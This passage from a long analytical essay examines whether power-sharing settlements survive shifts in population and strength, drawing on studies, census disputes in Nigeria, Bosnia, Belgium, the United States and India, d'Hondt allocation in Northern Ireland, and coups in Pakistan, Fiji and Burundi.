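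The bias can also go the other way, making power-sharing look better than it is, if rulers exclude the rivals they fear most and leave the safer groups in government. Wucherpfennig's model allows for both biases. In its estimates, the first is stronger on average, but the second may still dominate in some weak states.

Another approach is to find cases where something other than the danger of war decided who shared power. Wucherpfennig, Cederman and Hunziker used differences between British and French colonial rule to explain which of 167 ethnic groups were in government at independence. Bormann and colleagues cite the results as evidence that simple comparisons understate the benefits of power sharing. Sambanis cautions that the method works only if colonial rule affected later wars solely through who was in government, which is hard to establish.

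### Results that change with the coding

Scholars disagree about how many cases of power-sharing have followed civil wars since 1945. Sambanis reports that Fearon and David Laitin counted nine, while Hartzell and Hoddie counted more than 30. Fearon and Laitin looked at whether rebels had achieved their aims, rather than whether the sides had signed a formal settlement.

The results also depend on which list of civil wars is used. Graham, Miller and Strøm (2017) found that after a civil war, inclusive institutions helped democracies survive while dispersive ones endangered them. Sambanis repeated their analysis with a different list of civil wars and changed nothing else. The estimate for dispersive institutions after a war went from −0.44, an apparent danger, to +1.45, an apparent benefit, and both figures were statistically significant. The estimate for inclusive institutions rose from 2.1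 to 18.8. Such a large jump suggests that very few countries account for it.

That test measured whether a democracy survived for five years, but findings about whether peace lasts are also sensitive to coding. Cederman and colleagues (2015) had concluded that regional autonomy prevents conflict only if a government grants it before any violence. Sambanis summarises a 2019 paper in which he, Bormann and Mark Toukan corrected some of the coding and looked only at groups that had already fought a war. In this sample, autonomy granted before the war was associated with a higher risk of further fighting. The change of sample may explain part of the reversal, because it excludes every group that autonomy had kept at peace.

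The best-supported finding is that ethnic groups with a real place in government are less likely to rebel than groups shut out of it. Bormann and colleagues' global data show this, as do Wucherpfennig's later study and the 2019 paper, even after the coding changes. Stephen Gent, reviewing a 2022 book by Cederman, Hug and Wucherpfennig, says it also provides good evidence that sharing power in practice makes civil war less likely. These studies are not fully independent, because they share several researchers and rely on the same Ethnic Power Relations data. There is also strong evidence that many promises go unfulfilled. The evidence is much weaker on which institution works best and how much an extra guarantee helps.

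### When strength changes after the settlement

None of this shows what happens when one side becomes too strong for its agreed share of power. Suzanne Werner, a political scientist, studied a similar problem between states in *The Precarious Nature of Peace* (1999). She found that former enemies were more likely to fight again when their relative power had changed, and argued that such a change gives one side reason to seek better terms. Fearon's argument implies the same pattern. But states keep separate armies and rarely share a cabinet, so her result does not show whether vetoes or joint offices could have kept such a change from leading to war.

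In *Population Shifts and Civil War* (2007), Toft applied power-transition theory to ethnic groups within states. The theory holds that war between states is most likely when a rising challenger catches up with the dominant power. But most countries with several ethnic groups have never had a power-sharing settlement, so a link between population shifts and civil war would not by itself show that fixed shares of power caused the wars.

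Wucherpfennig's later study measures a group's strength by its population relative to that of the groups in government. Small groups seldom got a share of power, and larger groups were more likely to get one. Where rulers faced few restraints, groups about as large as the rest of the government were the most likely to get a share, and the chance fell for groups larger than that. Where institutions were strong, governments included nearly all the largest groups.

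These results concern only who gets a share in the first place, because the study compares stronger groups with weaker ones instead of following a group as its strength changes. The study also uses population to measure both a group's strength and the size of its share. That is reasonable for African governments, where other researchers have found that cabinet power roughly follows population. But it means the model cannot be used to identify a group whose strength has outgrown its share, as may have happened in Lebanon.

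In a 2019 paper, Bormann, Toukan and Sambanis recorded whether a foreign state had intervened in the last two years of a civil war, and on which side. Regional autonomy after the war was associated with a higher risk of renewed war if outsiders had helped the rebels, and a lower risk if they had helped the government. The researchers suggest that former rebels with a foreign backer have an alternative to the settlement, so the rebels may demand more, or the government may doubt that they will keep to the terms.

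The result fits the argument that sudden shifts are the dangerous ones, and it resembles what happened in Lebanon when Muslim leaders found an armed ally. But a record of past intervention shows only that a group might become stronger, not that it did or that war followed for that reason. The corresponding results for shares in central government also changed with small adjustments to the model.

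Other studies track changes in a group's share of power. Germann and Sambanis (2020) examined groups seeking self-determination and found that a recent loss of autonomy made a non-violent dispute more likely to turn violent. A government might take away autonomy because the group has become weaker or because it fears that the group is becoming stronger, and the data do not distinguish between these opposite shifts.

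Hartzell and Mehler (2019), in *Power Sharing and Power Relations After Civil War*, observe that researchers have mostly asked whether power-sharing prevents war and have paid little attention to how it changes the balance of power among the parties. A study that measured strength only at the signing would miss whatever a group gained from its new offices, while a later measurement would require separating the settlement's effects from those of births, trade and foreign aid.

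Most of the settlements in Cammett and Malesky's sample also either failed or reached the end of the study before population growth could have tested them. The median peace lasted 89 months, or about seven and a half years. If one community's share of the population grows by two or three percentage points a decade, as in the rough estimates for Lebanon, it would gain only about two points in that time.

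A direct test would compare each side's fixed share of power with yearly estimates of its population, arms, money and foreign support over several decades. It would also have to distinguish between war, takeover and agreed revision. None of the studies described here does all of this. Population should be the easiest of these factors to measure, but the governments of some divided countries have stopped counting each side's population.

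## Censuses that were suppressed, delayed or disputed

People have a much stronger reason to falsify a census when it decides who gets seats than when it only helps planners decide where to build schools. Suppose two regions with ten million people each divide 100 seats by population. If officials in one region add a million invented names, it gets 52 seats instead of 50. If the other region does the same, the split returns to 50:50, and the census overcounts the country's population by two million. Each region gets more seats by padding its figures than by reporting them accurately, whatever the other does.

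Cooley (2020), in *Consociationalism and the politics of the census in Bosnia and Herzegovina*, argues that fixed quotas encourage such contests by tying offices to population shares, while settlements that let voters decide how offices are shared do not. His comparison of Bosnia with Northern Ireland mostly supports this. But Northern Ireland's 1998 agreement allows a referendum on Irish unification, so people there still watch the numbers of Catholics and Protestants closely.

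Leaders who expect to lose from a census can refuse to hold one, as Lebanon's leaders have since 1932, or hold one without asking about language, religion or ethnicity. They can also argue over who counts as a resident, or let the census go ahead and keep dividing power by the old figures.

### Nigeria: the same share three times

At independence in 1960, Nigeria had three regions, and the North held 174 of the 312 seats in the federal lower house. That majority was based on the 1952–53 census, which put 54 percent of the population in the North, according to Country Studies' *Politics in the Crisis Years*. Before the next census, in 1962, politicians across the country told people that seats and development money depended on the result. Many enumerators took their figures from heads of families, and many people got themselves counted more than once.

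The National Population Commission's *Census Enumeration* gives preliminary figures of 22.01 million for the North and 23.25 million for the rest of the country. The North's share had fallen to 48.6 percent, which would have given it about 152 seats, five short of a majority. Southern politicians welcomed the result, but northern politicians rejected it. Prime Minister Abubakar Tafawa Balewa, a northerner, consulted the regional premiers and cancelled the census.

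Nigeria's new census in 1963 put the population at 55.6 million. Country Studies' *Census History* points out that this implies growth of 5.8 percent a year since the previous census, which is virtually impossible. At 2.5 percent a year, the population would have been about 39 million. Quartz's *The story of how Nigeria's census figures became weaponized* attributes the North's recovery to an extra 8.5 million people, for a total of 31 million. The figure more often cited for the North is 29.8 million, or 54 percent of the country, exactly the same share as before. The Eastern Region's government challenged the census in court and lost.

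Nigeria allocated seats by regional population, not by ethnic quota, so Cooley's distinction between fixed quotas and more flexible rules does not cover this case. Any formula that relies on a headcount gives people a motive to inflate the count, even if the formula does not mention ethnic groups.

The dispute embittered the 1964 federal election, but two coups and the massacres of 1966 intervened before civil war began in 1967. The government also threw out the next census, held in 1973. The 1991 and 2006 census forms left out religion and ethnicity, but this was of limited help because a person's state is often a good guide to both. PRB's *Objections Surface Over Nigerian Census Results* (2007) gives provisional 2006 figures of 75 million people in the northern states and 65 million in the southern ones. The North's share was again 54 percent. Similar growth rates in the North and South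 could explain the unchanged share, but many southerners suspected that officials had arranged it.

One of the objectors was Bola Tinubu, then governor of Lagos, which the count had ranked second in population to the northern state of Kano. He became president in 2023, after his predecessor had postponed a census planned for that year, and Nigeria has still not held it.

### Bosnia: who lives here?

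Bosnia's 1991 census, the last before its war, recorded a population that was 43.5 percent Muslim (the group now called Bosniak), 31.2 percent Serb and 17.4 percent Croat. The war of 1992–95 drove about two million people from their homes. Bosnia did not hold another census until October 2013. Before that census, campaigners urged people to write "Bosniak" on the form rather than "Bosnian" or "Muslim", so that the Bosniak total would not be split.

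The statistical agencies then argued for more than two years about whom to include. Many Bosnians worked or studied abroad but kept a home in the country. Officials in Republika Srpska, the mainly Serb half of Bosnia, wanted to exclude some 196,000 people whom they did not consider permanent residents. The state agency included them and published its results on 30 June 2016, a day before the legal deadline. It counted 3.53 million residents, of whom 50.1 percent were Bosniak, 30.8 percent Serb and 15.4 percent Croat. Bosniaks exceeded half the population by only about 4,000 people, so their majority depended on who counted as a resident. Republika Srpska rejected the results and published its own, with about 58,000 fewer people on its territory.

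A Bosniak majority gained no extra seat in the three-member presidency. The constitutions of both halves of Bosnia require public institutions to hire in proportion to the 1991 census until the return of refugees is complete. Using newer figures would reward the armies that had expelled people. Cooley notes that Serbs now make up four-fifths of Republika Srpska's population, up from little more than half before the war.

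The 1991 census figures therefore formally protect people who fled, but an institution cannot easily hire Bosniaks who have settled in Sweden. The 1991 figures are also no longer used everywhere. In 2018 the election commission used the 2013 census to divide seats in the upper house of the Bosniak–Croat half of Bosnia, over the objections of the largest Bosniak party.

### Belgium: removing the question

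Belgian censuses asked about language from 1846, and a 1932 law tied municipal language rules to the answers. A municipality had to offer services in the other national language if 30 percent of its residents spoke it, and its official language changed if a majority did. French was spreading outwards from Brussels, partly because it led to better jobs, so Dutch speakers could lose territory at every census.

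The Belgian government held back the language results of the 1947 census until 1954, when three more suburbs joined bilingual Brussels. Flemish politicians complained that many people had named the language they aspired to rather than the one they spoke. As the next census approached, many Flemish mayors refused to handle forms with a language question. Parliament dropped the question in 1961. The following year it fixed the language border by law and moved some towns and villages to other provinces to fit the border.

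French speakers could still move to a Flemish suburb, but their arrival no longer changed its official language. Some people never accepted the side of the language border on which they had been placed. In Voeren, a group of villages transferred from French-speaking Liège to Dutch-speaking Limburg, a quarrel over a mayor who would not prove that he knew Dutch brought down the national government in 1987. The dispute stayed almost entirely political. Belgium ended only the language count, which had caused the trouble, and still redistributes seats in its lower house by total population every ten years.

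### The United States: a decade without reapportionment

The 1920 census was the first in which more than half of Americans lived in towns and cities. Congress had redistributed House seats after every earlier census, as the Constitution requires, often by enlarging the House so that few states lost members. In 1921 the House voted to stay at 435 seats. The Senate did not pass that bill, and members from states that stood to lose seats blocked later bills. Some argued that enumerators, who worked in January, had counted farm labourers as city residents when they were only spending the winter there.

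The 1910 census figures determined each state's US House seats throughout the 1920s and its electoral votes in the presidential elections of 1924 and 1928. California's population more than doubled between 1910 and 1930, but the state kept 11 seats.

Under a law passed in 1929, members of Congress who feared losing seats could no longer block reapportionment by delaying. After each census, the president would report how many seats each state was due in a House of the existing size, and those numbers would take effect unless Congress chose others. After the 1930 census, 27 seats moved at once, and California's total rose to 20. But the law did not require districts within a state to have equal populations, and many states left theirs badly unequal until the Supreme Court intervened in 1964.

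### India: frozen at 1971

India's constitution gives states seats in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, in proportion to their population. Parliament adjusted the shares after the censuses of 1951, 1961 and 1971. In 1976 Indira Gandhi's government froze them until after the 2001 census. *What the delimitation fight means and why this time is different* (Patel, 2026) explains that the aim was to avoid taking seats from states that had followed national policy by promoting family planning. A later amendment extended the freeze until the first census after 2026.

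Birth rates fell much faster in the south than in the north. *Delimitation After Defeat* (Tillin, Vaishnav and Robaina, 2026) reports that Bihar's population has grown by about 215 percent since 1971 and Kerala's by 70 percent. On the 2011 census figures, each of Bihar's members represented 2.6 million people and each of Kerala's 1.7 million. The table gives the paper's estimates of how seats in a house of the present size would be distributed if they followed population.

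| State | Seats now | By 2011 census | By 2026 projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil Nadu (south) | 39 | 32 | 29 |
| Kerala (south) | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| Rajasthan (north) | 25 | 30 | 31 |
| Bihar (north) | 40 | 46 | 49 |
| Uttar Pradesh (north) | 80 | 88 | 91 |
| Seats that would change hands nationally | – | 26 | 36 |

The southern states are richer and help finance the northern ones. Tillin and colleagues describe an informal balance in which the south gets extra seats and the north gets extra money. The ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) is strongest in the states that would gain seats, so southern leaders fear losing influence to the party as well as to the north.

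In April 2026 India's government proposed to enlarge the Lok Sabha to as many as 850 members. Ministers promised that no state's share would fall, but the bill did not include that promise, so the southern states had no legal guarantee that it would be kept. PRS India's *The Delimitation Bill, 2026* notes that the bill would have let parliament choose by simple majority which census to use, and that using the 2011 census would have cut the southern states' shares. The bill won 298 votes to 230, short of the 352 it needed.

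In November the government returned with a bill to write the promise into the constitution, giving every state 50 percent more seats and keeping the shares frozen until 2051. ABC News' *India's lower house passes landmark legislation to expand Parliament* (2026) reports that the lower house approved it on 1 December by 363 to 166, with at least two major opposition parties changing sides. The Congress party alleged that the government had won votes through threats and money. Two days later the upper house passed the bill by 177 to 65 (Bakshi, *Constitution 132nd Amendment Bill On Delimitation Crosses Rajya Sabha By 177-65*, 2026). At least half the state legislatures must still approve it, which The Express Tribune's *India's parliament approves landmark bills to expand legislatures, redraw electoral map* (2026) calls a formality because the governing alliance has the votes it needs.

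The law minister expects the new house to have 816 members, according to Hindustan Times' *Delimitation work likely to need until at least '29 poll cycle* (2026). A commission will redraw constituencies within each state using the latest published census, so votes should become more equal within states but remain unequal between them, the reverse of the American arrangement after 1929. Opposition parties worry that the BJP will draw the new boundaries in its own favour, which the government denies.

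### Is it safer not to count?

Those who favour not collecting or publishing census figures argue that publication turns vague grievances into precise demands. This happened within weeks of Nigeria's 1962 census, when southern politicians could point to a majority and northern ones could see what they stood to lose. The best evidence that not asking can help comes from Belgium, which dropped the language question and also ended the rule that gave the answers political consequences. Dropping the question alone would have left officials to fight over some other measure of who spoke which language. India's freeze also spared it a north–south dispute over seats for decades, though nobody knows how serious that dispute would have been.

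The objection to leaving seat allocations unchanged is that populations keep changing, and India is the clearest example. The political scientist Alistair McMillan estimated in 2001 that 19 seats would have to move between states to match that year's census. The equivalent figure is now 36. After the 1971 census, parliament could give the faster-growing states more seats without taking any from the others by adding 21 members. Tillin and colleagues calculate that doing the same today would require a house of about 775 members, 232 more than now.

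Freezing seat allocations until a set date also turns gradual population change into a sudden loss of seats. If India had adjusted its seats every ten years, Tamil Nadu would have lost two or three at a time. Instead it faced losing ten at once after the 2027 census. In Fearon and Powell's bargaining model, sudden losses are the dangerous kind. Parliament responded by moving the date to 2051. Hindustan Times' *A bigger Lok Sabha, a wider imbalance* (2026) describes India as moving further from votes of equal value. Northern birth rates are falling too, so the gap may widen more slowly, but the next correction will probably be larger than the one parliament avoided.

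The American case is a smaller example of the same pattern, since ten years of delay contributed to a shift of 27 seats. It also shows that a large correction can be peaceful. The states that lost seats had no armies of their own and could expect to win future elections with their remaining members. Indian states are in a similar position.

Bosnia and Nigeria offer less support to either side. Bosnia's 1991 figures still support a claim that matters to many refugees, but they describe a population that no longer exists. The 2013 count settled little because the two halves of the country could not agree on its results. Nigeria has cancelled a census, repeated one, left out the sensitive questions and postponed the next one, and its regions still distrust the figures. A new count would help only if the groups that lost from it believed the results, and they have had little reason to believe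 the earlier ones.

People living through a large population change notice it even when the state refuses to hold a census. Lebanese leaders argued about a Muslim majority for decades without a census to prove it. Without a trusted figure, each community can believe the estimate that suits it, and this overconfidence makes a bargain harder to reach.

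## Fixed quotas and rules that adjust themselves

Settlements that divide offices by election results do not need an agreed census. Northern Ireland has allotted most of its ministries this way since its 1998 agreement, which largely ended three decades of violence. Unionists there want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists want a united Ireland.

### How the d'Hondt method works

The Belgian lawyer Victor d'Hondt devised the formula in the 1880s. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Understanding the D'Hondt Method*, he wanted to accommodate the different language groups and political traditions in Belgium's parliament. When parties use it to form a government, they choose ministries one at a time. Before each choice, officials divide each party's votes by one more than the number of ministries it already has. The party with the highest result chooses next.

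Suppose parties A, B and C have 45, 35 and 20 percent of the vote, and there are seven ministries.

| Choice | A | B | C | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 35 | 20 | A |
| 2 | 22.5 | 35 | 20 | B |
| 3 | 22.5 | 17.5 | 20 | A |
| 4 | 15 | 17.5 | 20 | C |
| 5 | 15 | 17.5 | 10 | B |
| 6 | 15 | 11.7 | 10 | A |
| 7 | 11.3 | 11.7 | 10 | B |

A and B get three ministries each and C gets one. If A then falls to 38 percent and B rises to 42, each party keeps the same number of ministries, but B now chooses first and can take the finance ministry. If A falls to 30 percent and B rises to 50, A gets two ministries, B gets four and C gets one.

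Because there are only seven posts to divide, a party's number of ministries changes in steps. If C stays at 20 percent, A keeps three ministries as long as its vote is between about 34 and 46 percent. A declining party can therefore lose a quarter of its voters before it loses a ministry, and then it loses only one.

### Northern Ireland's ministries and its two top posts

The Northern Ireland Assembly has 90 members, who register as unionist, nationalist or "other". They elect the justice minister by a cross-community vote. The other seven ministries are divided among the parties by the d'Hondt method, based on assembly seats rather than votes. The party that holds Justice starts that count with one ministry already counted.

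In the May 2022 election Sinn Féin, a nationalist party, won 27 seats and the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) won 25. The Alliance Party, which belongs to neither bloc, won 17, the Ulster Unionists won 9 and the nationalist Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP) won 8. When the parties formed an Executive in February 2024, Alliance already held the Justice ministry, so it started at 17 ÷ 2 = 8.5 and chose last, narrowly ahead of the DUP, which had 8.3 for a third ministry. Counting the two top posts and Justice, Sinn Féin had four members of the Executive, the DUP three, Alliance two and the Ulster Unionists one.

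The first minister and deputy first minister have equal powers, and if one resigns the other loses office. The law requires them to come from different designations. D'Hondt would not suit these posts, because a party with more than twice the seats of any rival would get both. Normally the largest party in the largest designation names the first minister, and the largest party in the next designation names the deputy. But if the largest party overall belongs to a smaller designation, it names the first minister and the largest party in the largest designation names the deputy, as the Institute for Government's *Northern Ireland government formation* explains.

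That exception applied in 2022. Unionists still had 37 members to the nationalists' 35, but Sinn Féin was the largest party, so it became entitled to the first minister's post, which a unionist had always held.

### The DUP's refusal, 2022–2024

The change of title gave Sinn Féin no extra power, yet the DUP would not nominate a deputy first minister until January 2024. The party also withheld the votes needed to elect a Speaker, so the assembly met seven times but could not start work. Civil servants ran the departments, and the British Parliament kept postponing the deadline for another election.

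The DUP said it was protesting against the Northern Ireland protocol, the part of the Brexit deal that created special trading arrangements for the region. Its first minister, Paul Givan, had resigned over the protocol in February 2022, three months before the election, so losing first place cannot have started the boycott, though it may have made returning less attractive. The party went back after the British government offered new laws on Northern Ireland's place in the United Kingdom and £3.3 billion.

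Joint government broke down in Northern Ireland, as it had in Yemen in 1993, and did not resume for two years, but nobody went to war. The Irish Republican Army had given up its weapons in 2005, and London continued to fund public services. Neither was a result of the D'Hondt formula, which Northern Ireland uses to divide ministries among parties.

Sinn Féin had used the same power itself. Its deputy first minister, Martin McGuinness, resigned in January 2017, and Northern Ireland then had no Executive for three years. Now that Sinn Féin is the largest party, it wants to remove that power. It proposes that no single party should be able to block the Executive or the election of a Speaker (4ni, *Sinn Féin To Press Stormont Reforms*, 2026). As Emerson describes the plan, smaller parties could replace a larger one that refused office (*Sinn Féin’s plans for Stormont reform are historic. Naturally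 they’re being ignored*, 2026). The SDLP proposes something similar (4ni, *SDLP Unveils Three-Phase Plan To End Stormont Stalemate*, 2026).

Some DUP politicians want to use their veto again. *Second DUP politician calls for collapse of Stormont* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported in October that a member of the assembly had joined the MP Carla Lockhart in urging the party to withdraw its deputy first minister, which would force out First Minister Michelle O'Neill. A month earlier, The Irish Times had found little desire to bring down power-sharing, in *Stormont staggers on, but this is a dangerous moment for Northern Ireland* (2026). Lockhart has since left the DUP, according to *Unionism splinters again* (The Irish Times, 2026). Voters elect a new assembly in spring 2027.

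### Voters outside both blocs

D'Hondt treats Alliance like any other party, but several other rules do not. In an Institute for Government example, the DUP has 30 seats, Alliance 21 and Sinn Féin 19, but Sinn Féin still names the deputy first minister because nationalists are the second-largest designation. Alliance could get a top post only if it became the largest party overall or if "others" outnumbered unionists or nationalists.

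Important votes also need support from both blocs. A measure passes with half of all members and half of each bloc, or with 60 percent of all members and 40 percent of each bloc. In 2022 the DUP's 25 members, unlike Alliance's 17, could defeat a measure alone, because the other 12 unionists were less than 40 percent of their bloc. If the unionist bloc shrank to 20 members, 13 of them could still block a measure supported by the other 77 members.

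Members registered as "other" have sometimes had to claim a different affiliation. In November 2001 David Trimble lacked the majority of unionist votes he needed to be re-elected first minister, so three Alliance members registered as unionists for the vote.

*Public opinion on the Northern Ireland Assembly and Executive* (McCaffrey and Graham, 2026) brings together surveys on possible reforms. In an April 2022 poll of 1,000 people, 62.5 percent wanted the votes of nationalist, unionist and "other" members to count equally, and 7.8 percent disagreed. A 2024 survey asked what should happen when a first or deputy first minister resigns. About 34 percent would pass the nomination to the next party in the same bloc, 20 percent would pass it to the next-largest party from any bloc, and 16 percent would let the Executive fall, as happens now. Keeping the nomination within the bloc would ensure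 that a unionist and a nationalist still held the two posts, while opening it to any party could leave one community without a guaranteed post.

### Four other ways to revise shares

South Tyrol, a mainly German-speaking province that Italy annexed after the First World War, has a system that names the groups but lets their shares change. Under its 1972 autonomy statute, officials divide public jobs among German, Italian and Ladin speakers in proportion to how many people declare themselves members of each group at the census. Italian speakers held most state jobs in 1972, so the authorities phased in the new shares over about thirty years as posts became vacant. German speakers rose from about 63 percent of declarations in 1971 to 69 percent in 2011, and their share of posts rose accordingly.

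Many Italian speakers resented their losses, and in 1985 a neo-fascist party came first in local elections in Bolzano, the provincial capital. But Italian speakers could still rely on a national government that their own group controlled. The rule is harder on people who do not want to choose a group. In 1995 officials barred the Green politician Alexander Langer from running for mayor of Bolzano because he had refused to declare his group. Stojanovic (2018) finds that such people are politically marginalised in South Tyrol, Northern Ireland and four other systems.

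Switzerland's parliament elects the seven members of the national government, and no law sets how many seats each party gets. In 1959 the four main parties settled on dividing the seats two, two, two and one, which became known as the "magic formula".

| Party (under its 2003 name) | Vote in 1959 | Seats | Vote in 2003 | New seats | Seats by d'Hondt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 26.4% | 2 | 23.3% | 2 | 2 |
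| Free Democrats | 23.7% | 2 | 17.3% | 2 | 1 |
| Christian Democrats | 23.3% | 2 | 14.4% | 1 | 1 |
| People's Party | 11.6% | 1 | 26.7% | 2 | 3 |

In 1959 the d'Hondt method would have produced the same split. By 1999 the right-wing People's Party had about doubled its vote, but parliament refused it a second seat. In 2003 the party came first and threatened to go into opposition. Parliament then replaced a Christian Democrat with the People's Party leader, Christoph Blocher. An informal share can therefore change without a constitutional amendment, but the change may come late and under threat. Parliament voted Blocher out in 2007, and his party spent a year in opposition while the government carried on without it. The delay did little damage because the parties were competing for seats in a state that none of them could take over by force.

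Austria and Hungary renegotiated how they split shared expenses but kept their political equality fixed. Their Compromise of 1867 created two states with one monarch, a joint army and a joint foreign policy. Each parliament sent sixty delegates to approve the common budget, although Austria had more people and initially paid 70 percent of most shared expenses. The two sides had to renew the financial quota every ten years, and by 1907 Hungary's share had risen from 30 to 36.4 percent.

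The renewals let payments follow the growth of Hungary's economy, but each one also gave politicians a chance to make unrelated demands. In 1897 the Austrian prime minister, Kasimir Badeni, needed Czech votes for the renewal and tried to win them with new language rules in Bohemia. German-speaking deputies blocked parliament's work, and riots forced him out. If the two parliaments could not agree on the quota, the emperor could set it for a year. The union lasted until Austria-Hungary lost the First World War, so nobody can say whether renewable payments would have kept it together in peacetime.

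After a civil war between their supporters killed some 200,000 people, Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives agreed to share power equally for a fixed period. From 1958 to 1974, they would alternate the presidency and divide congress, the cabinet and public jobs equally. The Liberals usually had more voters, so the Conservatives could expect to lose their equal share when the pact expired. This could have been the kind of sudden loss that makes a declining party fight.

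The parties softened it in 1968 by agreeing to keep equal shares of the cabinet until 1978 and to give the second-largest party a fair part afterwards. The Liberals won the 1974 presidential election easily and kept appointing Conservatives. War between the two parties did not return. But the pact had barred anyone not running as a Liberal or Conservative from national office, and left-wing guerrilla groups formed in the 1960s. A later group, M-19, took its name from the date of the 1970 presidential election, which its founders believed the government had stolen.

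### The case for fixed quotas

A shrinking group most needs guaranteed offices when it no longer has the votes to win them. If its leaders expect the group to fall from 40 to 20 percent of the electorate, they are unlikely to disarm in return for a share of offices that will halve as well.

In Sciena's *Power-sharing and its side effects*, the political scientist Andreas Juon similarly argues that naming the groups in the constitution gives minorities their strongest guarantee of a voice, and that after a civil war this may be the only way to secure peace. Belgium, for instance, guarantees its French-speaking minority half of the cabinet. Juon and Bochsler, in *Consociational Democracy after Civil Wars*, expect warring parties to seek rigid rules that turn their military power into lasting political power.

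Supporters of flexible shares can reply that a minority can keep its vetoes, rights and self-government while the number of ministries it holds follows the vote. Suppose ministries make up 60 percent of what two groups are dividing, and language rights, schools and regional powers make up the other 40 percent, which the groups split equally and permanently. If one group's vote falls from 50 to 20 percent, it keeps 20 percent of the total from the permanent split and 12 percent from ministries, or 32 percent in all. It would have kept 50 percent under a fixed equal quota and 20 percent under a fully proportional rule.

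The rising group might also keep the mixed arrangement. If it has an 80 percent chance of winning a war that destroys a fifth of the total, it can expect 0.64 of the original total from fighting. A fixed half would give it less than that, but the mixed arrangement gives it slightly more, 0.68.

Vetoes and rights cannot fully replace offices. A group with a veto can stop a new law, but it cannot make a hostile minister hire its members or investigate attacks on them. Rights need courts that the majority will obey. A fixed veto also becomes harder for the majority to accept as the minority shrinks, as the example of the 13 unionists suggests. Negotiators could exchange some vetoes for guaranteed rights as a group declines, but the group would then have to trust the courts more when it was weakest.

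### What research says about the two types

The main comparative study, Juon and Bochsler's *The two faces of power-sharing* (2022), covers constitutions in 138 countries between 1945 and 2016. It scores each country from 0 to 1 on corporate rules, which name the groups, and on liberal rules, which reward parties for votes or require large majorities. It then examines whether a country became more democratic when its scores changed.

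Moving from no liberal rules to the fullest set was associated with a rise of 0.99 on a 0-to-1 scale of free elections and 0.82 on a broader democracy scale. The same change in corporate rules was associated with falls of 0.34 and 0.09, though the second could easily be due to chance. Few countries ever change their rules that much, so the direction is more informative than the size. The researchers had expected power-sharing to help most after civil wars, but liberal rules seemed, if anything, slightly less effective then.

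The advantage of liberal rules held up in most of their further tests, but the harm from corporate rules disappeared when they studied yearly changes in democracy instead of its level. Corporate rules even appeared beneficial in one test that matched similar countries. This partly supports Bogaards, who thinks that scholars exaggerate the faults of corporate systems. He also argues that liberal systems are hardly liberal, because politics in both kinds revolves around groups.

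The study measures democracy, not how long settlements last. Its categories also don't distinguish fixed shares from adjustable ones. Under its definitions, a quota like South Tyrol's would count as corporate because the quota names language groups, even though the shares change with every census. No comparable study has tested whether adjustable shares last longer when one group keeps growing.

Juon's work on public attitudes bears more directly on why settlements break down. *Inclusion, Recognition, and Inter-Group Comparisons* (Juon 2023) argues that explicit guarantees do most to reduce the grievances of the minorities they name. According to the Sciena profile, however, excluded minorities become less satisfied as others gain guarantees, a reaction Juon compares to envy. Liberal rules reduce dissatisfaction less but spread the benefit more evenly. His results also suggest that formally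 including large minorities in sub-Saharan Africa makes a coup by the majority more likely.

### Which shifts a formula can absorb

A proportional formula works best when vote shares change gradually, provided that votes reflect what each side could gain by fighting. In the earlier two-round model, suppose each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the vote. If the rising party goes from 50 to 60 percent, the declining party gets 0.5 and then 0.4 from peace, which is more in total than the 0.8 it could expect from an immediate war. If the rising party jumps from 10 to 90 percent, the declining party gets 0.9 and then 0.1 from peace. That total of 1.0 is the same as under a fixed half, and the declining party still does better by fighting immediately, which would give it an expected 1.44.

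Formulas also miss changes that do not appear in election results. If two parties still have half the votes each, but a foreign patron raises one side's chance of winning a war to 90 percent, the d'Hondt formula still gives each party half the ministries, even though the stronger side could expect 0.72 from fighting. Some important questions also cannot be settled by proportional division. Northern Ireland's parties can share out seven ministries, but they cannot split sovereignty over the region 55 to 45 between Britain and Ireland.

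Parties that can govern alone can ignore a formula as easily as a quota. The Swiss parties, the Colombian Liberals and the DUP all had reasons to stay in joint government, or return to it, that were unrelated to how seats were allocated. They needed partners or money, or expected to lose a future election. In Yemen both sides agreed that seats should follow population, and the 1993 election applied that rule. But each side still had its own army, and a year later the northern army settled by force who would govern.

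## Seizing power before an expected loss, from Pakistan to Rwanda

When an election or an agreement is about to transfer power, the side that expects to lose has reason to stop the transfer while it still can, as the lower South did by seceding in 1860–61. In Pakistan, Fiji and Burundi, the losing side still had the army's support, and soldiers acted against the winners within about four months of the vote.

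| | Division of power before | Election result | What soldiers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 150 assembly seats each for East and West | December 1970: the East's Awami League won 167 of 313 seats | Attacked Dhaka on 25 March 1971 |
| Fiji | 22 seats for indigenous Fijians, 22 for Indo-Fijians, 8 for others | April 1987: a coalition backed mainly by Indo-Fijians won 28 of 52 seats | Staged coups on 14 May and 25 September 1987 |
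| Burundi | A Tutsi president, and at least as many Hutu ministers as Tutsi | June 1993: Frodebu, a mainly Hutu party, won 65 of 81 seats | Murdered President Melchior Ndadaye on 21 October 1993 |

East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, had about 54 percent of the country's people, but in 1955 its politicians accepted the same number of parliamentary seats as West Pakistan. West Pakistanis dominated the army, where only about one officer in twenty was Bengali. In 1970 the military ruler, General Yahya Khan, allocated seats by population instead. He expected many small parties to divide the new assembly, but the Awami League, which wanted almost complete self-rule for the East, won a majority without winning a seat in the West. Yahya postponed the assembly two days before it was due to meet, and the army attacked in the East when talks failed. It killed hundreds of thousands of people, though historians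 dispute the number. India intervened in December, and the East became independent.

In Fiji the quotas had not changed. Indigenous Fijians kept their 22 seats, and senators chosen by their chiefs could still block changes to land law. The new prime minister, Timoci Bavadra, was also an indigenous Fijian. But the chiefs' party had lost the government, which it had led since independence in 1970. Lieutenant Colonel Sitiveni Rabuka, whose army was almost entirely indigenous, overthrew Bavadra a month into his term. When Bavadra and the leader of the chiefs' party later agreed to share a caretaker government, Rabuka staged a second coup.

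Burundi's Tutsi, roughly 14 percent of the population, had controlled the state since independence. According to Human Rights Watch's *Choosing War*, Ndadaye, the first Hutu president, tried to reassure them by choosing a Tutsi prime minister from the opposing party and leaving the Tutsi-dominated army largely alone. That restraint left the army able to kill him, and soldiers did so. Foreign pressure then sent the soldiers back to barracks, but Hutu killed thousands of Tutsi in revenge, the army retaliated savagely, and a long civil war followed.

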